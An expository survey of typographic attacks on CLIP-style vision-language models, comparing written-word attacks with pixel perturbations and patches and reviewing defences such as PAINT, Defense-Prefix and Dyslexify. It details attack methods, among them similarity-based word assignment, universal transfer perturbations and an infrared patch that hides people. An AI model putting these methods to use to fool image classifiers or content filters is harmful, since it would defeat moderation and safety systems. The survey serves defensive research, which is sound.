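The notes in SCAM are all in English, even though some of the models tested were trained on many languages. Goh and colleagues had found neurons in OpenAI's CLIP that responded to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish. They found no case of CLIP linking a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although it could recognise scripts such as Arabic and Chinese. An English-only test may therefore understate how vulnerable the multilingual models are.

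### A different word on every image

Researchers have used CLIP to detect hateful content, fake news and illegal advertisements, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies typographic attacks on household robots. An attacker may want to get many images past a system, such as one that screens uploads. The screening system can't reject every picture that contains text, because many ordinary pictures do. But a moderator or a simple program could notice the word "trash" on hundreds of uploads.

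In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), Wang, Zhao and Larson therefore looked for ways to use each word only once. They attacked a ViT-B-32 model trained on LAION-2B, using photographs that it had labelled correctly and the 579 single-word ImageNet class names. As in OpenAI's test, the word appeared at eight fixed positions.

The attacker has to decide which word goes on which image. Giving the most effective words to the images that the model recognised most confidently worked hardly better than pairing them at random. Matching each image with a word that CLIP already considered similar to it worked much better:

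1. Sort the images by the model's confidence in the correct label, highest first.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the first image and every word.
3. Choose the most similar word that is neither the correct label nor already in use.
4. Go on to the next image and repeat.

On sets of 579 images, this raised the success rate by 21% compared with random pairing. Sorting the images first made little difference, so almost all the gain came from the similarity. The method put "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, on a dragonfly, and "ballplayer" on a baseball. It also put "sidewinder", a snake, on a pizza, a pairing that only CLIP's embeddings explain.

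This variety has two drawbacks for the attacker. Avoiding repeated words lowers the success rate, which rose when Wang and colleagues allowed each word to appear up to ten times. The attacker also gives up control over which wrong label the model gives. Any error counts as a success here, and calling a dragonfly a butterfly may do little harm, whereas an attacker who wants hateful images to pass as harmless ones needs particular labels. The words were also large and yellow, so anyone who looked at even one of the images would notice the added writing.

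## 2021 to 2026: typographic attacks compared with pixel attacks and patches

Goh and colleagues judged typographic attacks weaker than adversarial patches because they work only on models that respond to written words, but stronger in that the attacker computes nothing and needs no access to the model. Even a six-year-old could carry one out. The best words did roughly as well as the computed patches of 2017, though on a different model. When OpenAI announced the research, it also wrote that both attacks work on real objects but that a typographic attack takes only pen and paper.

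If words and computed patterns exploit the same weakness, a defence against one might also work against the other. Stanislav Fort, who later co-designed the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, compared the two kinds of attack within days of OpenAI's report.

### Fort's stickers on CIFAR-10

Soon after CLIP's release in January 2021, Fort found that faint pixel changes could easily alter CLIP's label, usually in fewer than 100 gradient steps (*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*). An image altered to match one class name also matched related descriptions of that class.

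In March, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* tested handwritten labels. Fort wrote the CIFAR-10 class names on paper, cut them out as image files and pasted them onto the test photographs. Without these stickers, CLIP labelled 87.37% of the 10,000 photographs correctly. When every photograph carried a sticker with its correct class, accuracy rose to 100%, which means the stickers corrected all 1,263 mistakes. The result is better evidence of CLIP's ability to read than of its ability to recognise objects, since a program that read only the stickers would also score 100%.

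In Fort's examples, a sticker naming the object correctly did not protect the label from pixel attacks, even though the word and the object agreed. CLIP had mistaken one frog for a bird, and a sticker reading "FROG" corrected the label. A faint pixel change then made CLIP confidently label the image "automobile", although the sticker was still legible.

Fort also tried wrong stickers. The word moved the label away from the object, and a faint pixel change to the combined picture then moved it to a third class. To find out where the pixel change did its work, he restricted it to different parts of the picture. In one example, a bird carried the word "DEER" and the attack aimed at "automobile":

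- **Changes anywhere.** CLIP answered "automobile" with 98% confidence.
- **Changes outside the sticker only.** CLIP answered "automobile" with 96% confidence, although every letter was intact.
- **Changes inside the sticker only.** The same budget had less effect, and CLIP still gave "deer" a small probability.

In many other cases, changes confined to the sticker failed to alter the label. In a typical failure, an attack meant to produce the label "ship" raised the probabilities of both "ship" and the bird in the photograph, but neither overtook the word on the sticker. Fort interprets this as a sign that the attack had partly damaged CLIP's ability to read the sticker, which weakened the word's influence on the label.

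Fort acknowledges that the sticker's limited area may explain some of these failures. By the linear argument, if the gradient is spread evenly, changes confined to a sticker that covers a quarter of the picture can shift the score only a quarter as far as changes to the whole picture. Fort did not test the attack on an equally large area elsewhere in the picture, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the lettering.

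He then moved the altered "DEER" sticker to new photographs. The probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" both rose slightly, but the classifier's label for the object in the photograph did not change. The pixel pattern depended on the picture it was computed for, and it also reduced the word's effect on the classifier.

In a last experiment, Fort alternated the two attacks. He put a "TRUCK" sticker on a cat, which moved the classifier's output part of the way to "truck", and then attacked the pixels to get "dog". Another "TRUCK" sticker changed the label back to "truck", another pixel attack changed it back to "dog", and so on. The latest attack generally determined the label. One likely reason is that each pixel attack was computed on the image with all the earlier stickers in place, while each new sticker covered part of the pixel attack's pattern and changed the image that the pattern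 had been fitted to.

Rohin Shah, who summarised these experiments in his weekly Alignment Newsletter, thought the tests with altered and moved stickers had no simple interpretation. The experiments are still fairly good evidence that legible text and fragile pixel patterns affect the label in separate ways, because a pattern that leaves every letter untouched can override the word, even when the word is correct. Both act on the same embedding, so each can cancel the other's effect. Fort shows examples for a single model and gives no success rates, and on 32-by-32-pixel photographs a readable sticker hides much of the object.

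### Both attacks on CLIP and on ordinary classifiers

Fort did not test an ordinary classifier for comparison. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Wang, Jia and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on CLIP and on networks of the same design trained on ImageNet labels.

Wang and colleagues tested ten untargeted pixel attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Four of the attacks had full access to the model. Another four were computed on a substitute model, an ordinary ResNet-152, and relied on transfer. The other two estimated the gradient from the model's output probabilities. For the typographic attack, they wrote a randomly chosen wrong class name at eight positions on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

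The table gives accuracy in every column but the last. The attacks in the white-box and transfer columns use the basic iterative method, which applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly.

| Model | No attack | White-box pixels | Pixels computed on ResNet-152 | Pixels found by queries | Random word | Gave the written class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.1% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 68.7% | 0.03% |
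| ResNet50, CLIP | 59.9% | 0% | 54.3% | 30.5% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 78.7% | 2.1% | 77.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 0% | 62.8% | 41.0% | 45.1% | 13.1% |

With full access, the pixel attack defeats every model in the table, so it hardly distinguishes CLIP from the others at this budget. The models differ more under DeepFool, another method, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median change was 0.0020 for the ordinary ResNet50 and 0.0002 for CLIP's version. The CLIP figure is about a twentieth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. CLIP also started from lower accuracy, so more of its images may already have been close to a decision boundary.

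The models differ much more in their response to written words. The ordinary ResNet50 predicted the written class for about 15 of the 50,000 images, fewer than random guessing would produce. It still lost more than 7 percentage points of accuracy, probably because the letters hid or disturbed parts of the object. CLIP's ResNet50 lost 37 points, and some of that loss may have the same cause. The 40.4% in the last column is better evidence that CLIP reads the words, because covering an object would not make a model predict the particular word written on it.

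Accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't separate errors caused by the meaning of a word from errors caused by the writing covering the object. On CIFAR-10, with four copies of a word on each tiny picture, CLIP's ResNet50 gave the written class 99.4% of the time. The ordinary ResNet50 did so only 8.2% of the time, but its accuracy was just 13.9% because the writing covered most of the object. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer would have succeeded against both models.

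The words in this benchmark were random, whereas OpenAI had searched for words that fooled the model. Even so, RN50x4, the model OpenAI had studied, classified 44.2% of the ImageNet photographs as the class written on them.

For an attacker without access to CLIP, random words seem a better choice than patterns computed on an ordinary ResNet-152. The words lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet50 by 37 points and that of its ViT-B/32 by 18, while the patterns lowered them by less than 6 and less than 1. Query attacks did better than the words against the ViT-B/32, lowering its accuracy by 22 points, but the attacker must be able to send many images to the model and see its probabilities. The benchmark did not test patterns computed on other CLIP models, which are better substitutes for the target than an ordinary ResNet-152.

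### Computed attacks on CLIP in 2025 and 2026

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single faint pattern $\delta$ that lowers the accuracy of many CLIP models on almost any kind of image. The pattern moves each picture's embedding away from its original position. If $f_i$ is one of $k$ image encoders available to the attacker, the pattern minimises the average cosine similarity

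$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

with a budget of 12/255. The objective involves no class names, so the attacker doesn't need to know which task the model will perform. A second version instead pulls every image towards a sentence that the attacker has chosen.

To save computation, Huang and colleagues use only a few of their dozens of encoders at each step. The program keeps a running score of how well each encoder resists the current pattern and picks the most resistant, with a bonus for encoders it has seldom used. With a pool of 16 encoders, using four per step took 2.3 days on one graphics processor, compared with 8 days for all 16.

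They tested the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool and on eight image datasets, measuring success as the share of its original accuracy that a model lost. On average, a pattern computed on one encoder removed 48.4%, and patterns from pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders removed 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6%. The best earlier method removed 51.6%. On ImageNet, the pattern from the largest pool removed 63.4%, which would reduce a model's accuracy from 70% to about 26%.

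Most of the gain comes from using more encoders. Choosing the encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%, 2.3 points less than careful selection. The attack therefore depends mainly on how many public CLIP models are available, and anyone can download these.

The patterns contain shapes that resemble buildings and fragments that look like lettering but don't form words. CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on satellite images, the patterns looked like satellite images. The patterns thus seem to reflect the training data, as CLIP's response to written words does. However, a person cannot tell what label a pattern will produce by looking at it, whereas an attacker who uses a written word usually knows the label in advance.

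Patterns computed on CLIP can also fool models that do not recognise written words. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses a public CLIP model and a written description of the target to attack task-specific models, including ones unrelated to CLIP. A handwritten note would almost never make such a model predict the class written on it, as the 2024 benchmark's results for ordinary classifiers showed.

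Researchers have also computed patches against CLIP. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a physical patch for infrared cameras. In its examples, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 recognised people with at least 96% confidence without the patch, but labelled them "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" or "frisbee" when the patch was in view. The label varied from picture to picture, so the patch is more useful for hiding people than for producing a particular label. Infrared cameras record heat, so a note in ordinary ink would probably be illegible in their images, which gives computed patches an advantage over written ones.

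Other attacks don't fit the usual limits on how an image may be changed. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) distorts a picture as if its surface had wrinkled. A genetic algorithm, which tries many settings and combines the best ones, searches for the wrinkles most harmful to each model. Accuracy fell by 54 percentage points for one ViT-B/16 and by 32 for a much larger ViT-G/14. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* computes single images that each score highly for many different descriptions, though people see nothing in them that matches those descriptions.

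Qraitem and colleagues argue that computed noise is designed around a network's internal workings, whereas words and logos exploit associations that the model learned from web images. Many models learn from similar images, which may explain why text and logos chosen for one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. The text and logos still worked when they were small or partly transparent.

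### Effects on people and on defences

According to the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, faint patterns computed to fool several vision models at once also bias human viewers slightly, and larger changes bias them more. At a perturbation size of 2, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the bias was 2 to 3%. This effect on people's average choices is measurable but far smaller than the effect on an undefended classifier, which fails almost completely.

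The attacks also need different defences. Adversarial training trains a network not to rely on fragile features, but Huang and colleagues report that it does not protect CLIP encoders against patches, or against faint changes measured differently from those used in training. A legible word also changes the image by more than the small limits used in that training. A defence against typographic attacks can reduce the model's ability to read. For example, *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off attention heads that pass written text to CLIP's class token, which is suitable only when the user doesn't need the model to read text.

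| | Faint pixel attack | Adversarial patch | Written word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and access | Programming, plus the model's weights, similar public models or many queries | The same, plus a printer for use on real objects | Pen and paper, with no access to the model |
| Models affected | Nearly all image networks, though adversarial training helps | Ordinary classifiers, detectors and CLIP | Only models that have learned to read |
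| Transfer | Poor from an ordinary classifier to CLIP, but good from many CLIP encoders to others | Uneven, and rare against the commercial cars tested | Good among models like CLIP, though some resist much better than others |
| Area used | Usually the whole picture | One region, often 2 to 10% of the picture | About 7 to 8% in OpenAI's test, or one sticky note |
| Visibility | Hard to see | Obvious, with no clear meaning | Obvious, but easily mistaken for a normal label |
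| Effect on people | A small bias in their choices | They notice a strange sticker and can still name the object | They read the word and can still name the object, sometimes more slowly |
| What a fix must remove | Reliance on fragile features | The power of one small region to decide the label | The power of a word to stand in for the object |

A written word can be in plain view without arousing suspicion, because people ignore labels, price tags and notes all day. Its visibility therefore matters less than it may appear from the table. A faint pixel pattern is harder to notice, but the attacker usually has to alter the image file to add it.

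### The dispute over whether CLIP makes a mistake

Fort did not think a sticker should count as a traditional adversarial attack. Shah went further in the Alignment Newsletter, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at DeepMind. He objected that the phrase "typographic adversarial attack" makes CLIP look stupid. A user who shows CLIP an apple with a note reading "iPod" is in effect asking it to complete the caption "an image of ...". CLIP has to choose one class name, and "iPod" may be reasonable even if the model also represents the apple and the paper. Shah therefore advised against saying that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod".

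The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the problem had already been solved. He considered these attacks only "in the most generous interpretation possible", since CLIP can tell a written word from the thing it names, and he counted its ability to connect the two in its favour. He blamed the class names, which can be ambiguous even without an attack, and pointed Shah to demonstrations in which fuller descriptions made the attack much less effective. Shah accepted them as evidence that CLIP "knows" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

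In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" on it. Given only "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", CLIP chose the dog. It chose the cat when they offered descriptions such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". They conclude that CLIP can almost avoid the attack with such descriptions, and that "CLIP itself is not flawed".

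They also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contribute most to a score. For descriptions of a cat it highlighted the animal's face, and for descriptions of a dog it highlighted the writing. When the description mentioned a "word" instead of an "image", the highlighted area moved towards the writing. The image encoder had therefore recorded both the animal and the writing, and the choice of descriptions determined which one affected the result.

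This supports Shah's caution about what CLIP "thinks", but it is weaker evidence that better descriptions solve the problem, because the description that worked contained the attacker's word. A user who doesn't know the word in advance would have to combine every object with every possible word. Even if the attacker used only the names of other classes, the 1,000 ImageNet classes would require 999,000 descriptions. A program could compute their embeddings once and store them, but the list would still omit "trash", "senors" and every logo.

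A description that names both the cat and the dog may also score well simply because the picture contains a cat and the word "dog". A harder test is whether CLIP scores the true description, "a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", above "a dog with the word 'cat' written on it". A model that only registers both concepts would have trouble distinguishing the two.

Gains were smaller in larger tests. Qraitem and colleagues added descriptions of the attacking text or graphic to the class descriptions, using a captioning model to describe the graphics. This lowered success rates by at most 15%. Wang and colleagues tried prompts that a program had optimised for accuracy on ImageNet. With these, CLIP's ResNet50 gave the class written on the image for 44.9% of images, compared with 40.4% with the usual prompts. Choosing a prompt for ordinary accuracy therefore offered no protection, but this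 is little evidence about prompts that mention writing, since the optimised ones did not.

The opposing view judges the model's answer by what the user wanted. *Not What You Asked For*, the 2026 paper on household robots, describes the attack as text that overrides the model's visual judgement. A robot told to fetch an object has to act on one answer, and if that answer is wrong, it doesn't help the user that the model's embedding also contained the right one. The same is true of a filter that lets a hateful image through because of a harmless word written on it. A person would have understood that both users were asking about the content of the scene.

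Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's response to written words with the Stroop effect, which helps to separate the two positions. Written words interfere with people's answers too, so a strong response to writing is little evidence of stupidity. But people usually still name the ink colour correctly because they can follow the instruction to ignore the word, while CLIP often got the colour wrong.

In the classic experiments, the ink colour has little effect on how fast people read the word, but in CLIP the object can also interfere with reading. For example, a model asked to read the word "eraser" on a photograph of eggs may answer "egg". This suggests that CLIP mixes the two sources of information more thoroughly than a person does, and that reading too well is not its only problem.

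A person taking a Stroop test hears the instruction separately from the list of colours. CLIP receives no separate instruction, only the user's descriptions, and it compares each one with everything in the picture, including the writing. Shah and Branwen are therefore right that the answer "iPod" does not prove that CLIP failed to recognise the apple. The answer is correct for a user who wanted to know what was written on the note, but wrong for a user who asked for the object, and for that second user the note fits the usual definition of an adversarial example.

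## 2022 to 2026: defences against typographic attacks

When CLIP is used to name the object in a picture, its label should not depend on any writing in the picture. In 2022, researchers began working on this by training CLIP, or a small addition to it, on pictures with misleading words. More recently, they have also switched off the attention heads that process text. Both approaches correct many errors, but the standard tests don't use words chosen to defeat the defence being tested.

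### Removing spelling from the embedding

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether CLIP's ability to spell can be separated from its ability to recognise objects. Using only the image encoder, they compared ImageNet photographs with pictures of the 1,000 class names in print. The closest name was correct for 10.6% of photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance, so the encoder links written words with the things they name. CLIP also matched pictures of random letters to the right string out of 20,000 in 62% of cases, compared with 76% for real words. Its ability to read letters therefore seemed partly separate from its ability to link words with their meanings.

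Their defence multiplies every embedding, of images and text alike, by a learned matrix $W$ that reduces its 512 numbers to 256. They trained the matrix on ImageNet photographs to which they had added random words or letters. Training brings some pairs of embeddings together, such as the same photograph with and without the added word. It pushes others apart, such as a photograph and the text of the word written on it. In simplified form, the loss is

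$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{visual}} - L_{\text{written}} + \gamma\,\|I - WW^{\top}\|$$

The last term pushes $W$ towards an orthogonal projection, which drops some directions of the embedding and leaves the others undistorted. Without this term, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 12.9%. With it, accuracy on those photographs fell to 50.4%, while accuracy on photographs with added text rose from 33.0% to 40.6%. Materzyńska and colleagues also trained the opposite projection, which keeps only spelling and worked best with 64 dimensions.

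### Fine-tuning with interpolated weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, changed the image encoder itself. They began by training it further on photographs of scenes with the wrong class name written on them. Further training of this kind often makes a network worse at other tasks, so their method, PAINT, then moves each weight part of the way back to its original value:

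$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If a weight was 0.20 before the extra training and 0.30 after it, $\alpha = 0.35$ gives 0.235. The engineer tries several values of $\alpha$, which requires no further training, and keeps the one with the best average accuracy on attacked and ordinary images.

Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on 110 photographs of objects with notes stuck on them. It raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 by 41 percentage points, even though the training images contained only digital text and showed none of the test objects. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point.

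### A learned token before the class name

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged. They added an invented word, or token, to the user's descriptions, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP turns each word into a vector before the text encoder processes it, and the vector for this token is the only thing that training adjusts. The loss has two parts:

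$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + \lambda L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence loss measures errors on pictures with a misleading word. The identity loss measures how much the token changes the class probabilities on ordinary pictures. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3. Removing the identity loss lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 60.9% to 55.4%.

Cheng and colleagues had shown that a fuller description can protect CLIP, but their description included the word the attacker wrote. Defense-Prefix also changes the description, but the user doesn't need to know that word.

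Because the token changes only the text, it also works with other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. Azuma and Matsui tried it on the object detector RegionCLIP, using pictures with a word written on every object. When they gave RegionCLIP the objects' positions, the token raised its score on a standard detection measure from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with 65.5 on pictures without the words. The gain was much smaller, from 11.0 to 14.4, when RegionCLIP had to find the objects itself.

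### The three methods on the same images

Azuma and Matsui compared all three defences on CLIP's ViT-B/32. The figures are average accuracies on ten ordinary datasets, on the same datasets with words added digitally, and on three collections of photographs, most of which show real notes.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Digital words | Photographed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
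| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The last column gives equal weight to collections of 1,000, 171 and 110 photographs. If every photograph counts equally, Defense-Prefix and the projection both reach about 60%, PAINT reaches 54%, and the undefended model 47%. Defense-Prefix is therefore no better than the projection against real notes, but it loses less than one point on ordinary images, compared with 12 for the projection.

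PAINT did much worse in Azuma and Matsui's test than in its original one, gaining 8 points instead of 41 on the 110 photographs that Ilharco and colleagues had taken. Azuma and Matsui used a smaller model and different training images. The model's size probably explains part of the difference, because Ilharco and colleagues had found that larger models are easier to mislead with text but also easier to repair.

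The projection and PAINT also change the image embeddings, so a company that has stored embeddings for millions of pictures would have to recompute them. With Defense-Prefix, it could keep the stored embeddings.

### Preference training and cleaner data

Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, adapted methods that developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. Each training example is a picture $x$ with a misleading word. The object's name $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and the written word $y_l$ is the rejected one. The text encoder $T$ stays fixed, and training changes the image encoder from its original version $I_{\text{ref}}$ to $I_\theta$. Progress on a picture is measured by

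$$h = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(I_\theta(x) - I_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\cdot\big(T(y_w) - T(y_l)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed scale. The value of $h$ grows as the picture's embedding moves away from the written word and towards the object. In one version of the method, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. Each picture then pulls on the encoder in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta h)$. With $\beta = 1$, the pull starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.12 once $h$ reaches 2, so pictures that the encoder already handles well have little further effect. A second term penalises changes to the probabilities on ordinary pictures.

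Afzali and colleagues report that this training makes CLIP more robust than standard contrastive training does and preserves accuracy on other tasks. They also point out that the loss lowers the probability of the written word faster than it raises the probability of the object. With more than two classes, some of that probability could go to another wrong label.

All these methods repair a model that has already learned to rely on text. Developers could instead remove text-heavy images, or captions that repeat the text, before training. Two findings suggest that this would help. Lin and colleagues found that such captions are enough to teach a model to read, and in SCAM, a model trained on unfiltered web images resisted handwritten notes better than one trained on images that CLIP had selected. The main obstacle is that training a large model from scratch can take hundreds of thousands of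 GPU hours, according to Ilharco and colleagues. Filtering is therefore an option for developers of new models rather than for people who use existing ones.

### Finding the heads that read

*Dyslexify* (2025) first locates where CLIP's vision transformers recognise written words. The researchers wrote a wrong class name at a random place on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After every layer, they trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the class token alone, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written word.

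The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. Accuracy rose after the attention step in each layer and tended to fall after the next step. This suggested that attention heads in the later layers carry information about the text to the class token.

To find these heads, the researchers added text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head directs the class token's attention. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention to image token $t$ in picture $x$, and $M$ is the set of tokens that contain text, the head's score is

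$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in M} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

A head's score is the sum, over all pictures, of the share of its attention that goes to the text. The text area took up two rows of tokens, so in a model with 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would direct 14% of it there. A few heads scored far above the average, all of them in the second half of the network.

A high score doesn't prove that a head causes errors, so the method tests the heads one at a time:

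1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Switch off the next head on the list, along with those already chosen.
3. If accuracy on pictures with text does not improve, switch the head back on and skip it. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If accuracy on ordinary pictures is now at least one percentage point below that of the original model, switch the head back on and stop.
5. Otherwise, leave the head off and return to step 2.

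A head that is switched off adds nothing to the class token, but it still moves information between the image tokens. The researchers also tested causation by varying how much the chosen heads attended to the image. The attack weakened as that attention decreased.

### Results of Dyslexify and a simpler rival

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with a wrong class name written on them. In the last column, text-detection software finds and blurs the writing before an unmodified CLIP model classifies the photograph.

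| Model | Heads switched off | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Dyslexify raised accuracy on attacked images by 17 to 22 points and changed accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 photographs by less than one point. Accuracy fell slightly more on some other data, with ViT-L losing 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 on food. On RTA-100, the collection of 1,000 photographed attacks, the five models gained 12 to 17 points.

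Blurring did better at every model size and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that blurring is a strong method but point out that the software has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify adds no work once the heads are switched off. Blurring resembles the early patch defences that searched for suspicious regions and erased them. Those defences failed against attackers who knew the search rule, and an attacker could similarly look for lettering that CLIP can read but the software misses.

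The researchers also compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L. Dyslexify was more accurate on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and on PAINT's photographs (76.4% against 71.8%), but Defense-Prefix was much more accurate on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs (82.8% against 60.6%). The RTA-100 result matters more because that collection covers 100 categories, while Materzyńska and colleagues' has fewer than 200 photographs of about 20 kinds of object.

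The researchers also tested Dyslexify on a medical model, whose errors could harm patients. WhyLesionCLIP is a version of ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1% when the researchers added misleading words. With Dyslexify turning off the reading heads, accuracy was 81.4% on the attacked pictures and 84.4% on the unaltered ones. Dyslexify recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on one dataset and about half on another, each with seven or eight diagnoses. A hospital would have little reason to go without this protection, since the model doesn't need to read to judge a lesion.

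### What a head passes on

A head may look at text without passing on what it says. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues therefore scored heads by what they transmit as well as where they look. They pick a random direction in the space of a head's outputs and calculate how strongly each image token would increase the output in that direction if it received more attention. For token $j$ the result is

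$$A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

where $A_j$ is the attention that the token receives, $V_j$ is its own value in the chosen direction and $F$ is the head's total output in that direction. If a token receives 20% of the attention and has a value of 3 while the head's output is 1, it scores 0.4. A token with a value below 1 scores less than zero, and the method ignores it. The method then compares the average score of tokens inside the text with that of tokens outside it.

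Most random directions have no particular meaning, but the method samples many for each head and averages the results. It examines only the last fifth of the layers and selects heads that score well above the others in their layer. The process took less than a minute on one graphics processor, using 1,280 pictures without class labels.

Liu and colleagues' method averaged 71.7% accuracy on RTA-100 across five models, compared with 67.0% for Dyslexify and 63.6% for Defense-Prefix. They gave Dyslexify the same small set of pictures as their own method. Dyslexify reached 68.5% in its original paper, which used the full ImageNet-100 training set, so limited data explains only part of the difference. The new method lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about half a percentage point.

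### Sparse features for each head

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activations as a few active features from a very long list. In 2025, Joseph and colleagues used such features to steer CLIP away from text. Liu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that this steering worked about as well as Defense-Prefix.

In the November paper, Liu and colleagues trained a related network with a separate list of features for each head, so that no feature mixes the outputs of several heads. For every feature, they collected the pictures that activated it most and measured how similar CLIP's embeddings of them were. The pictures for a duck feature are much alike, while those for a lettering feature may include a shampoo bottle, a book cover and a watermarked landscape, which have little in common except the text. Heads whose features have unusually low similarity are therefore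 probably the ones that respond to text. This measure, the Clarity Score, needs neither class labels nor pictures with added words. Liu and colleagues also tested a text score similar to the one in their July paper.

The score fails if the pictures used to calculate it contain only a few different words, because CLIP then treats unrelated pictures as similar. An attacker could seldom exploit this, since the model's owner chooses the pictures.

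In another test, scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16, and a fairly similar one in ViT-H/14. These heads seem to respond to how writing looks rather than what it means, so switching them off should also defend against attacks that use words the researchers never tried.

### Switching heads off only when they fire strongly

Dyslexify's researchers had noticed that one reading head in ViT-B pays more attention to the picture when it contains text. On ordinary photographs, the head was also active when there was a watermark or a copyright notice. Liu and colleagues turned this kind of signal into a switch. They measured the size $\varphi$ of each selected head's contribution to the class token on pictures without text, and recorded its average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In use, the defence switches the head off for a particular picture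 only if

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

With an average of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold $\theta$ of 1, the head stays on at a value of 4.8 and is switched off at 5.2. The researchers chose $\theta$ separately for each model using half of a set of attacked images, so this step needs labelled examples of attacks.

The table gives average accuracy for five models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The pictures in the last column contain words that an image-editing model added in seven styles, such as neon signs and billboards.

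| Defence | Unaltered ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT's photographs | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score, heads always off | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score, heads off when needed | 81.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text score, heads always off | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
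| Text score, heads off when needed | 81.2% | 69.4% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The largest gain was on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, where ViT-H/14 rose from 39.4% to 86.2% with the heads always off. The smallest gain was for ViT-L/14 on PAINT's 110 photographs, where none of the four versions of the defence produced a gain large enough to rule out chance.

When the Clarity Score chooses the heads, the conditional switch recovers most of the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures. It makes little difference with the text score, which reduced accuracy less to begin with. Under attack, accuracy is 0.5 to 2.5 points lower with the switch on the collections in the table. The switch helps ViT-bigG/14 most. With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, this model lost 3.3 points on unaltered photographs when the heads were always off, and 0.4 points with the switch. The loss of up to 1% given in the paper's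 summary is true only of the average.

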